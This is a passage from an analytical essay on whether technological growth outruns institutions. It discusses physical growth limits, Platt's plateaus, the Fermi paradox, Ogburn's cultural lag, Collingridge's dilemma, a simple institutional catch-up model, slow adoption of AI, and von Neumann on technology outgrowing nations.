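The required expansion speed reaches the speed of light, c, when the radius X = 3c/r, where r is the annual growth rate. At 3% growth the limiting radius is 100 light years, and at 15% it is 20. Beyond that radius, the reachable volume grows at most with the cube of time. A sphere 1,000 light years in radius that expands at the speed of light gains 0.3% in volume a year.

Colin McInnes, a space engineer, called this barrier the "light cage" in 2002. He expected a civilization that hit it either to collapse or to restrain its growth deliberately, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014). Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that humanity would reach the barrier after about 1,340 years of growth at 3%, or 240 years at 15%. In both cases, it would already have been using more than the Sun's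 whole output for decades or centuries. Exponential growth must therefore end, but the light cage would stop it far too late to help anyone govern a planet or a star.

Computing could keep growing for a long time even if energy use levelled off next year, because present hardware is far from the thermodynamic limit on computing. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature produces at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Present hardware performs around 10^12 arithmetic operations per joule. Each operation erases many bits, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but they leave room for improvement by several orders of magnitude. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle be even more efficient.

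### Platt's plateaus

Technologies often stop improving long before they reach a physical limit, because the next step costs too much or is no longer worth taking. In *The Step to Man*, the University of Chicago biophysicist John Platt (1965) argued that this was about to happen almost everywhere. He thought society was in the middle of a single great transition, much like adolescence, and that many of its growth curves were already leveling off. He expected that if humanity survived the danger of nuclear war, it would complete the transition in 30 or 40 years, and life would then be calmer than at any time in the twentieth century.

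This is the best case against the second premise, because Platt expected growth to level off at a point existing institutions could manage. He thought social arrangements were approaching forms that could absorb "orders of magnitude of further technical development" without much more restructuring.

His reasons, given sixty years ago, varied by field. Physics limited the speed of travel around the Earth, since anything moving at about 17,000 miles an hour is already in orbit. Money limited particle accelerators, the machines physicists use to smash atoms and their parts together. In other cases, further progress would make little difference. For example, a trip around the world had once taken months and by then took about a day, so cutting it to six hours would matter much less.

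| Field | Platt's view in 1965 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Travel speed | Jets had brought travel to an effective plateau | Airliners still fly at about 600 miles an hour; the supersonic Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003 |
| Size of bombs | Nobody needed larger ones | The largest bomb ever exploded dates from 1961 |
| Research spending | The US share would not rise far above 3% of the economy | About 3.4% in 2022 |
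| Access to space | The level reached by 1975 or 1985 might last for centuries | Nobody has gone beyond the Moon's neighbourhood, but reusable rockets have made reaching orbit more than ten times cheaper than it was with the Space Shuttle |
| Population | 6 billion by 2000 and 12 billion by 2040 at the current rate; contraception might stop it at about 6 billion | 6.1 billion in 2000 and 8.3 billion now; growth has slowed but not stopped |
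| Accelerators | Many physicists doubted that energies would rise another 100,000-fold in 35 years | About 20-fold by 2000 in beam energy, but about 35,000-fold in effective collision energy |
| Computers | Designers expected gains of 10 to 100 times, and not another 100,000-fold in 20 years | About 600-fold in 20 years, 100,000-fold in just over 30, and more than 100 billion-fold by 2024 |
| Infectious disease | Medicine had "essentially wiped out" malaria and tuberculosis | Tuberculosis still kills over a million people a year, and malaria about 600,000 |

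Platt's forecasts were most accurate for speeds, sizes and budgets. The computer designers he consulted correctly predicted that speeds would not rise by another factor of 100,000 in 20 years. The fastest machine of 1964, the CDC 6600, could do about three million arithmetic operations a second, and the Cray-2 of 1985 could do 1.9 billion. But speeds did not level off after that, and in 2024 the El Capitan supercomputer in California reached 1.7 × 10^18 operations a second.

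Platt's physical reason for expecting growth to level off was that signals inside a computer cannot travel faster than light. Individual processors did stop getting much faster in the mid-2000s, at a few billion cycles a second, though mainly because of heat. Engineers got round the problem by running many processors at once.

Accelerators followed a similar course. Cost did hold them back, and in 1993 the US Congress cancelled a giant collider already under construction in Texas. But physicists had found a cheaper way to reach high energies. A beam that hits a stationary target uses most of its energy pushing the debris forwards, while two beams that meet head-on can put nearly all of theirs into the collision. Whether accelerators had levelled off by 2000 therefore depends on the measure used. The beams of the Tevatron, near Chicago, had only 20 times the energy of the largest machine under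 construction in 1965, but a machine with a stationary target would have needed a beam 35,000 times as energetic as the 1965 machine's to match the Tevatron's collisions.

Platt's most serious mistake was to underestimate how much computers would change ordinary life. Writing before personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, he found it "a little hard to see" how even a dramatic extension of computers' powers could change people's attitudes and habits as much as computers already had. He also wrote that once television could cross the oceans, there was little left to do in communication except extend the networks. He was literally right, but extending the networks to billions of people was itself a large change.

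He did allow that new fields of exponential progress might appear "again and again", but he expected research budgets to limit them. He exempted scientific knowledge and biological technology from his plateaus. He underestimated how much growth a series of separate technologies can produce, even when each one levels off. If a new technology arrives every 20 years with a ceiling ten times as high as the last one's, the best available performance grows tenfold every 20 years, or about 12% a year, even though each technology follows its own S-curve.

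A plateau in a technology helps the institutions that govern it. Aviation regulators have had sixty years to learn about airliners that fly at roughly the same speed. But this experience was of little use to anyone trying to write rules for the internet. For the second premise to fail, the supply of new technologies would have to stop, or at least slow greatly.

### Whether the supply of new technologies will last

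Some economists think growth is slowing. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, they found that research productivity, meaning the growth that a given amount of research produces, halves about every 13 years. At that rate, a country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady, which it cannot do forever if its population has stopped growing.

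Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues disputed part of this in 2025. Using 46 years of records on American firms, they found that patents per researcher had risen and that the link between patents and firms' growth had stayed fairly stable. They traced the slowdown to causes unrelated to patenting. If they are right, the supply of ideas may be stronger than growth statistics suggest, although patents are a poor measure of an idea's importance.

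Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, described in 1998 how progress might level off without one. He used "singularity" for the arrival of intelligence greater than human, after which people could no longer predict events. He considered this one of the more likely futures, but he also took seriously a future without superhuman intelligence, in which engineers' tools and designs would become too complex for them to manage and progress as a whole would level off. In his novels this takes a few hundred years.

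Vinge expressed the idea as a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each thousandfold increase in computing power would then bring the same gain. He did not claim the law was true, but he suggested watching how people built their largest systems for signs of which future was coming. He would bet on saturation if they kept writing software as exact instructions, and on the singularity if the most powerful systems became unpredictable and more like animals than machines.

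The strongest AI systems now fit the second description fairly well, since their makers train them on data and cannot fully predict their behaviour. This is evidence against Vinge's route to saturation, but his test was only a guess about what the two futures would look like. This evidence also does not settle whether machines can find new ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. If they cannot, research productivity may be the most important limit, because it could slow growth within decades without any law or treaty.

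### What a silent sky can show

If every growing civilization eventually levelled off or destroyed itself, we would not expect to see signs of enormous ones. Some researchers have tried to reason backwards from the apparently empty sky to learn about the limits of growth.

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, start from the usual puzzle. An expanding civilization could cross the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, and the galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, so somebody should have reached Earth by now. They object that this assumes exponential growth, which on Earth has often ended when a resource ran out. Some human societies also haven't expanded this way, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, who are as intelligent as anyone else. Our failure to find other civilizations would then show only that fast growth doesn't last. Civilizations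 that grew slowly, or that had collapsed, could still be out there.

They conclude only that the silence makes it somewhat more likely that humanity must slow its growth to avoid collapse. The limit might lie beyond the planet, so that a civilization could safely keep growing until it filled its solar system. Or exponential growth may be sustainable, but no civilization has managed it.

How strongly the silence of the sky suggests that fast growth always fails depends on the other explanations for it. Suppose someone initially gives a 50% chance that fast growth always fails and a 50% chance that it can last. If it always fails, the sky will be silent. If it can last, the sky may still be silent because civilizations are very rare. If the chance of this is 80%, silence raises the probability that growth always fails to just 56%. If the chance is 10%, the probability rises to 91%. Nobody knows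 which figure is closer to the truth, because Earth is the only inhabited planet anyone has studied.

Some later writers have been less careful in describing the Sustainability Solution. In *The Grass of the Universe*, Likavčan (2025) takes it to rule out civilizations that colonize solar systems or galaxies. Haqq-Misra and Baum think nearly the opposite, that a humanity which slowed its growth would still have the chance to colonize the galaxy.

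The Sustainability Solution does not explain why growth should fail everywhere. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose a mechanism, which they take from research on cities. When a city doubles in population, its economic output, its patents and its crime more than double. These quantities grow roughly as N^1.2, where N is the population, so a city twice as large has about 2.3 times as much of each. The corresponding growth equation is

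dN/dt = aN^β − bN,

where a and b are constants and β is about 1.2. Whenever β is greater than 1, a city large enough to be growing follows a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, as von Foerster's population formula did. A real city would run out of resources first. It can avoid this with an innovation that resets the curve, but the next crisis then comes sooner, after an interval proportional to 1/N^(β−1).

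Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the whole world into one such city. Crises would come faster and faster until one arrived before the innovation that could deal with it, and civilization would collapse. They call this "asymptotic burnout". The alternative is "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilization sees where it is heading and prioritizes stability over growth. Their partial examples of awakening are the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the reduction of nuclear arsenals and the halt to commercial whaling. Burnt-out and awakened civilizations would both be hard to detect.

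Wong and Bartlett state that there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis. Burnout also looks slow by the hypothesis's own numbers. With β at 1.2, the population has to grow 100,000-fold for the interval between crises to shrink to a tenth of its length. They suggest in effect that β might rise if machines did most of the communicating. If β exceeded 2, the intervals would shrink so quickly that their sum would be finite, and the civilization would face a fixed deadline. This is conjecture, since nobody has measured β for a society of machines.

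Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, question the inference from cities to civilizations. A pattern found in cities need not hold for a whole civilization, and it doesn't even hold for all cities. In India, for example, crime grows more slowly than city population, with an exponent of 0.87. A city can also draw people, food and energy from elsewhere, which a planet cannot do. They also argue that Wong and Bartlett's historical cases, such as Angkor and Babylon, were local failures after which other societies took over the people, skills and resources. When the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half carried on for centuries.

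These are good objections. Their other argument is weaker. They expect future governments to get better at spotting and controlling dangerous growth, partly with the help of AI, and they point to learning from COVID-19 and the Chernobyl disaster. But the dispute is over whether governments learn fast enough, and two examples cannot settle it.

Wright and colleagues had already criticized the Sustainability Solution on other grounds. They accept that exponential growth soon reaches even the highest physical limits, and that humanity's energy use on Earth must peak within a few centuries. But they see no reason why reaching a limit should cause a permanent collapse rather than just slower growth. An explanation of the silence also has to apply to every civilization at all times, since a single exception could fill the galaxy. They call ignoring this requirement the "monocultural fallacy".

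A civilization spread over many stars would be hard to destroy all at once, because its members would be too far apart to share an economy or a government. It could also grow slowly and still fill the galaxy. Wright and colleagues assume that each settled system launches one ship every 10,000 years, and that the ships are no faster than today's space probes and have a range of about 33 light years. The stars also carry the settlers along as they drift past one another. Under these assumptions, the galaxy fills up within a billion years. Stable societies might spread further than fast-growing ones, because they would last longer and could launch more ships.

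This argument seriously weakens the Sustainability Solution as an explanation of the silent sky, but it weakens the worry about humanity much less. To resolve the Fermi paradox, the explanation must cover every civilization, so a single one that spread would refute it. Humanity is one civilization on one planet, and it could collapse even if most others did not. Part of Wright and colleagues' optimism also comes from their definition of intelligent life as life that can overcome local shortages by using energy.

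The silence is weak evidence about whether growth must level off. Wright and colleagues stress that radio searches have covered only a tiny part of the possible signals, places and times. They also consider it quite possible that humanity is alone in the galaxy, in which case the silence would not be evidence about growth at all. Even a collapse need not explain the silence. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a statistical analysis of nuclear war and the Fermi paradox, points out that a war matters to the puzzle only if the survivors do not soon rebuild technology that others could detect. If they fail to rebuild in only half of cases, the estimated time a civilization stays detectable roughly doubles.

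### Plateau or collapse

A plateau and a collapse both end growth and might look the same from a distance, but they affect institutions very differently. On a plateau, a society keeps its technology and its laws, and even a slow legislature can catch up with a problem that has stopped growing. In a collapse, the courts, regulators and treaties may fail along with the power stations, so an end to growth through collapse does not spare institutions the problem described in the second premise.

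Dutil and Dumas compare two Pacific islands. One of them, Easter Island, is the standard example of a society that used up its resources and collapsed. Economists have modeled its decline, and in later versions of these models, a society avoids collapse only if its institutions restrict resource use. The history behind the models is now in doubt, because Moreno-Mayar and colleagues reported in 2024 that ancient DNA from the islanders shows no sign of a population crash before Europeans arrived.

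On Tikopia, a much smaller island, the early settlers cut down forests, depleted the fish and drove some birds to extinction. But between about 1000 and 1800, their descendants kept the population at around 1,300 through abortion, infanticide and allowing only first-born sons to have children. In the same period they replaced slash-and-burn farming with orchards and gardens that imitated the natural forest, and got rid of their pigs, which they valued highly but which ate too much.

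Tikopia shows that a society can stop growing for centuries, and how harsh the rules may have to be. Dutil and Dumas think the control needed to do this across a whole civilization is largely beyond present abilities. The islanders could see the damage for themselves and knew everyone who had to obey the rules. No government or treaty has the power to limit the world's total energy use.

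## Why laws, habits and skills change later than technology

Under the argument's third premise, institutions might fail because they adapt too slowly or because their authority doesn't reach far enough. The mathematician John von Neumann thought limited reach was the harder problem, but researchers have studied slow adaptation for longer, starting with accidents in American factories.

### Ogburn and the injured workers

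In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called this delay cultural lag. He distinguished a society's material culture, such as its tools, factories and houses, from its adaptive culture, the customs, laws and forms of government that help people live with those things. The two depend on each other but change at different speeds. The lag is the period after new machines arrive when the old rules are still in force but fit the new conditions badly.

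Ogburn's main test case was the law on accidents at work. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and the ordinary law of negligence, which let an injured person sue whoever was at fault, was adequate. Factories and railways then made accidents common, while courts gave employers three new defences. An employer did not have to pay if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless himself, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's carelessness. In one New York study of 902 injured workers, 397 received no money.

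Workers' compensation replaced these lawsuits with almost automatic payments based on the injury rather than on blame. No American state had a general law of this kind in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 states had one by the end of 1921. Ogburn judged that the country had needed such laws since sometime between 1850 and 1870. He dated their arrival to about 1915, a lag of about half a century. Applying the accident rates of the 1910s to earlier decades, he estimated that between 1870 and 1910 industrial accidents killed 300,000 men and disabled nine million for at least four weeks.

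The lag's end date is fairly firm, but its start date is a judgement. Counting instead from 1884, when Germany adopted compensation and the remedy became known, would make the lag about 30 years. An employer who believed that workers freely accepted the risks of their jobs would have seen no lag. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of Ogburn's idea, critics attacked the idea as subjective, and it survived partly because it let social scientists take sides while appearing only to measure. The same criticism applies to anyone who now says the law is "behind" a technology without saying what the law should have been and when. This criticism is weaker for accidents than for most cases, because nearly every state chose the new system within about ten years of the first.

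Germany and the United States had much the same machines but adopted workers' compensation three decades apart, so technology alone cannot explain the delay. Ogburn's list of causes included that most state legislatures met only every two years and that courts struck down the early laws of Maryland, Montana and New York. The most important cause was that the workers who were injured were not the people who made the laws or would have to pay. He thought a society made up only of workers at risk of injury would have acted much sooner. Much of the lag therefore came from how power was distributed, which a society can change.

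Ogburn expected lags to multiply. Inventions build on earlier inventions, so material culture changes faster and faster. New lags therefore appear as old ones disappear, according to *William Fielding Ogburn*, a summary of his theory. He thought the backlog might grow until people cleared it all at once in a revolution. His argument is an early version of the third premise, although he considered his analysis too rough to support a definite prediction.

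Ogburn's theory assumes that technology usually moves first. He accepted that rules could come first, but only with a great deal of planning and foresight. In 1995, for example, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had widely adopted them. Ogburn's evidence also includes a case of law changing technology. Compensation laws made accidents expensive for factory owners, who began safety campaigns at about the same time. In a group of iron and steel plants, accidents became about half as frequent between 1912 and 1917. The laws were not the only cause, but factories were safer by the end of this period than they had been before the laws.

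### How fast people adapt

Ogburn compared how fast different parts of society change, while the journalist Alvin Toffler asked whether individual people could keep up. In a 1965 magazine article, Toffler described "future shock", a kind of culture shock that people suffer in their own country when it changes too fast. Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016) quotes a passage describing an imagined society whose members, including the weakest and most traditional, are all suddenly moved into a new world. According to Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, the educators Neil Postman and Charles Weingartner had already used the phrase "future shock" in a 1963 talk.

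In his 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*, Toffler extended Ogburn's theory. He argued that the parts of society had to change at matching rates, and that the pace of change in the environment also had to match the limited pace of human response. He gave a biological explanation for this limit. An unexpected sight or piece of news widens the pupils, tenses the muscles and triggers the release of a little adrenaline. If the novelty continues, stress hormones follow, and over the years these reactions wear the body down. Each person therefore has an "adaptive range", and those who face more change than it allows become ill or stop making sensible decisions.

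Toffler's evidence included Swedish experiments in which the adrenaline in medical students' urine rose by an average of 70% when they watched violent film clips. He also cited a British study of 4,486 widowers, whose death rate was about 40% higher than normal in the first six months after their wives died. He suggested that the many changes a widower has to make might matter more than grief.

This evidence does not show that faster technological change makes a population ill. Losing a wife is very different from getting a new telephone. In the Swedish experiments, stress hormones also rose when office workers watched a comedy they enjoyed, so these hormones are a poor measure of harm. Richard Rahe, a navy psychiatrist whose research Toffler relied on, tested the idea more directly by counting the recent life changes of about 2,600 American sailors and then recording their illnesses at sea.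 In 1970, he and his colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.12 between the two, so life changes accounted for 1% to 2% of the differences in illness.

Toffler also tended to equate the pace of technology with the pace of daily life. A nuclear power station is a large technological change, but the households that use its electricity live as they did before. In APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), a professional futurist judged people to be more adaptable than Toffler had forecast. This is only an opinion, but the evidence for a fixed biological limit on adaptation has not become much stronger since 1970.

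Economists have better evidence about skills. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan reported in 1993 that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who had lost their jobs at struggling firms were earning about 25% less, even six years later, than they would have otherwise. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2021 that American towns hit by competition from Chinese factories still had lower employment in 2019, nearly ten years after that competition stopped growing.

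Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed automatic exchanges in more than half of the American telephone network, which eliminated most operators' jobs in the cities concerned. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that ten years after the change, former operators were more likely than similar women to be in worse-paid work or to have no job. But young women who started work after the change were as likely to find jobs as those who started before it, mostly in offices and services. The labour market adapted within a generation, largely because new workers learned different skills, while many former operators never recovered. A working life lasts about forty years, so waiting for a new generation would no longer work if technology made most skills obsolete every ten years.

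People learn to use a new tool much faster than they change occupations or reorganize their jobs around it. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 39% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%. But their survey suggested that people used AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of their working hours.

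### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem that would remain even if legislatures acted quickly and workers adapted easily. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. The larger problems became clear only after people had chosen their homes and jobs on the assumption that they could drive.

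A faster parliament would not have helped much here, since it would only have passed a law against dust sooner.

Neither half of the dilemma always holds. Physicists knew roughly what a nuclear bomb would do before anyone had built one. Governments can also remove an entrenched technology, as they did with leaded petrol, but removal can take a long time. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes would be easy to notice and correct, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

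Lawyers call the lag between law and technology the pacing problem, a term in the subtitle of a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant, a law professor, identified two causes. Legislators write laws for the technology they know, and the wording stays the same while the technology changes. He also argued that legislatures, regulators and courts were becoming slower.

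A 1986 American law illustrates the first cause. It allowed investigators to obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, because storage was expensive then and Congress assumed that people had abandoned any message they left on a server for so long. Once people kept years of correspondence online, the same provision exposed far more of their private lives. In 2010, 24 years after the law passed, a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution required a warrant. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to add that requirement to the law, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

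A law can need revision before it passes. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, the draft contained almost nothing about general-purpose AI models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add rules for the models behind it before the act came into force in August 2024.

The table gives some idea of how long rules take to make. The first two rows come from reviews by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The other rows are single cases, and they count only the time after formal work began.

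| Rule or group of rules | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 58 US workplace safety standards, 1981 to 2010 | more than 7 years on average; from 15 months to 19 years |
| 16 US federal rules reviewed in 2009 | about 4 years on average; from 1 to nearly 14 years |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to force | 3 years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, from formal talks to force | 2 years |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, from conference to force | 21 years |
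| Treaty on biodiversity in the high seas, from first UN working group to force | about 21 years |

The ranges are more informative than the averages. The same American agency took 15 months over one standard and 19 years over another, so legal procedure alone does not determine the delay. There is also little evidence for Marchant's suggestion that rule-making has slowed down generally. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this claim in 2010 and found that extra procedures had not greatly hindered American agencies and were sometimes associated with faster rule-making. Long delays seem to affect mainly the rules that powerful groups oppose, which may well include those that matter most for a large new industry.

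In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization, asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. Developers and policymakers were to use the time to speed up work on new regulators, audits and liability rules. Everything in the table took longer than six months. *Future Shock*, a 2024 essay on AI policy that borrows Toffler's title, recounts a reply from Timnit Gebru and three other researchers, who said the letter ignored harms that AI was already causing, such as fake media and the exploitation of workers. The two groups wanted to regulate at different points in Collingridge's dilemma. The letter mainly concerned systems whose effects nobody could yet measure, while Gebru and her colleagues wanted rules for effects that people could already see.

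### A model of catching up

A simple model can make the idea of lag exact. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its main constant for real institutions. Let T be a society's capability, and let I be institutional capacity, meaning the level of capability that its present rules and skills can handle. Suppose that institutions always work on the gap between the two, and close it faster when it is larger:

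dI/dt = (T − I) / τ.

The constant τ (tau) is the number of years institutions would take to close 63% of the gap if capability stopped growing, so a larger τ means slower institutions.

If capability instead grows exponentially at a continuous rate g, institutional capacity eventually grows at the same rate and stays a fixed proportion below it. Putting I = rT into the equation, where r is that proportion, gives rg = (1 − r)/τ, and therefore

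I / T = 1 / (1 + gτ).

The lag in years is the time since capability was at the level that institutions can handle now. It equals ln(1 + gτ)/g.

| Growth of capability | I/T if τ is 20 years | Lag | I/T if τ is 5 years | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% a year | 0.70 | 17 years | 0.90 | 4.8 years |
| 3% a year | 0.63 | 16 years | 0.87 | 4.7 years |
| 15% a year | 0.25 | 9 years | 0.57 | 3.7 years |
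| doubling every year | 0.07 | 4 years | 0.22 | 2.2 years |

As growth speeds up, institutions trail technology by fewer years but can handle a smaller share of what it can do. If τ stays at 20 years, going from 3% growth to yearly doubling cuts the lag from 16 years to four, even though institutions adapt no faster, and the share they can handle falls from 63% to 7%. To keep that share at 63% with yearly doubling, they would have to reduce τ to about ten months. Evidence that laws now arrive sooner after an invention than they did in Ogburn's day therefore does not prove that institutions are keeping up.

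How far institutions fall behind depends heavily on whether growth levels off. Under hyperbolic growth, the share of capability they can handle falls towards zero. If capability follows the curve 100/(100 − t), it reaches 10 in year 90 and 100 in year 99. Institutions that start level with it and have a τ of 20 years reach only 4.6 and 13 in those years. Under logistic growth, institutions catch up. If capability first grows at 1% a year and levels off at ten times its original size, the same institutions can always handle at least 83% of it, and by year 300 they can handle 94%.

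The model overstates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that every increase in capability needs new rules. Many rules work at any scale. A workers' compensation law, for example, can cover ten times as many accidents without amendment, provided that somebody pays for the extra claims. The model understates the problem in another respect, because real institutions tend to change in jumps, as the American states did between 1910 and 1920, and the gap before a jump can be much wider than the formula predicts. A late correction can also overshoot, which never happens in this model when capability grows steadily.

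Its most questionable assumption is that capability keeps growing at the same rate however far behind institutions are.

### Slow adoption as a brake

Most technologies have little effect until many people and organizations use them. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster. In later work with a larger set of technologies, Comin and Martí Mestieri put the average lag at about 120 years for steam and motor ships and seven for the internet.

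After a technology reaches a country, organizations have to change before they benefit from it. The economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electric motors. Power companies opened their first central stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and they took another two decades to reach half. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one large engine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. Owners gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which often meant waiting until they needed a new building.

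Slow institutions therefore slow the technology as well. The philosopher Max More made this argument in 1998 in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of replies to Vinge, who expected machines of superhuman intelligence to transform the world almost overnight. More himself expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would have to work mostly at the pace of those slower organizations. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

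Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who study AI's effects on society, have since developed a similar view in more detail. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes advances in AI methods from the applications that companies build with them and from the adoption of those applications. Each stage has its own speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades. They find that in fields where mistakes can kill people, the use of AI trails decades behind the inventions.

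In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. They do not see such delays as good in themselves, and ask how testing could become faster without losing its purpose.

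If this view is right, the argument's premises work against each other, because slower institutions delay planetary-scale capability and so leave more time to write rules. The catch-up model can include this effect if capability grows at the rate g multiplied by I/T, so that growth halves when institutions can handle only half of what exists. With a τ of 20 years, a technology that could have doubled every year then doubles about every four years, and institutions can handle 23% of it instead of 7%. But slow institutions never stop growth completely in this model. If the technology's potential growth rate were four times higher, it would still grow about twice as fast, and the share institutions could handle would fall to 13%.

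Society can also change a technology's direction. In 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned that self-replicating technologies were carrying humanity forward with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid (2001) replied in *Don't Count Society Out* that he was looking for brakes in the wrong place, because technology and society shape each other through courts, markets, professions and protest as well as legislation. They argued that forecasters who look only at the technology miss this. In 1940, for example, the Caltech physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat homes and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by 2000, but it had only about 100.

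Brown and Duguid's main recent example was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable until groups in Europe put legal and regulatory obstacles in its way and protesters in India attacked companies that sold modified seeds. The company that licensed StarLink, a modified maize, earned less than $1 million from it, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when traces turned up in food supplies. American farmers now plant modified varieties on more than 90% of their maize, soybean and cotton fields, although Brown and Duguid quoted a supporter of the technology who had declared food biotechnology dead. Farmers in the European Union grow very few, so the obstacles worked where governments and their voters wanted them to.

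Brown and Duguid were less accurate about computers. They counted language processing among the technologies that were always just around the corner, and thought robots would lack conversational skills for a long time, but computers now converse fluently. Their scepticism was right about nuclear cars, which cost, safety and public opinion all impeded. The main obstacle to language processing was technical, and once engineers had overcome it, there were few social obstacles to slow its spread.

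Whether slow institutions delay a technology also depends on which institutions are slow. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, so a slow regulator delays the medicine. Nobody needs a regulator's permission to try a chatbot, so adoption can be quick while regulation is slow, and society gets the technology without the extra time a delay would provide. More than a third of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by the month the EU's AI Act came into force.

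Slow adoption gives the least protection when a builder needs few or no adopters. Armstrong and Sandberg's machines on Mercury would copy themselves using rock and sunlight, and nobody would have to buy one. An AI company that automates its own research is both the inventor and the only customer it needs. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and are testing how close it is, although they do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. Max More expected physical change to take time, but he made an exception for the case where advanced robotics and molecular manufacturing arrived before superintelligence. Vinge thought it plausible that superhuman machines would soon have their own infrastructure and no longer depend much on people.

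Langer's household reactors could spread only if millions of people bought them, which never happened, but a single government could build the bomb. The United States did so within three years of starting the Manhattan Project in 1942, and by 1967 it owned more than 31,000 nuclear weapons.

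## Technologies larger than any government's authority

Nuclear weapons also showed that institutions can fall short even when they are not slow. A country's laws about the bomb did not bind other countries, whose bombs could still destroy it. Von Neumann, who had helped to design the bomb and was by then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued in his Fortune magazine essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) that the effects of peaceful technologies were also outgrowing national borders. The essay is an early statement of the size mismatch.

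### Running out of room

Since the Industrial Revolution, energy had become cheaper, machines easier to control and communication faster. Von Neumann thought people had mostly used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits fix how long most activities take. Faster technology therefore enlarged the area that each activity affected.

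A day's travel illustrates this, though the example is not his. A rider who covers 100 kilometres in a day can reach an area of about 31,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Belgium. A train that covers 1,000 kilometres can reach an area a hundred times larger, nearly the size of India. An airliner can reach almost anywhere on Earth in about a day, and a faster one cannot reach any more of it.

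Political and economic units grew along with technology's reach. Von Neumann called this growth a safety factor, because a wider and more integrated world could absorb the tensions that new technology caused. The Earth's size ends this growth, and he saw the first signs of this limit in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia was big enough. Better aircraft and nuclear weapons then made Russia too small as well. He expected existing nations soon to be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

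Once technologies span the whole planet, making them faster shortens events instead of spreading them over a larger area. A ballistic missile crosses an ocean in about half an hour, but governments cannot deliberate much faster than they did in the age of steamships. At planetary scale, institutions' slowness and their limited reach therefore become parts of the same problem.

Later history contradicts the claim that political units grow with technology. The United Nations had 76 members at the end of 1955 and 154 in 1980, because the European empires broke up, and it now has 193. Technology's reach increased in those years while the typical state shrank. This makes the mismatch worse than von Neumann described, but small countries have managed to live with jets and telephones without becoming part of larger states, in large part through narrow agreements about one subject at a time. For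 example, twenty European states founded a telegraph union in 1865 so that messages could cross their borders, and it still exists.

### Bans and small decisions

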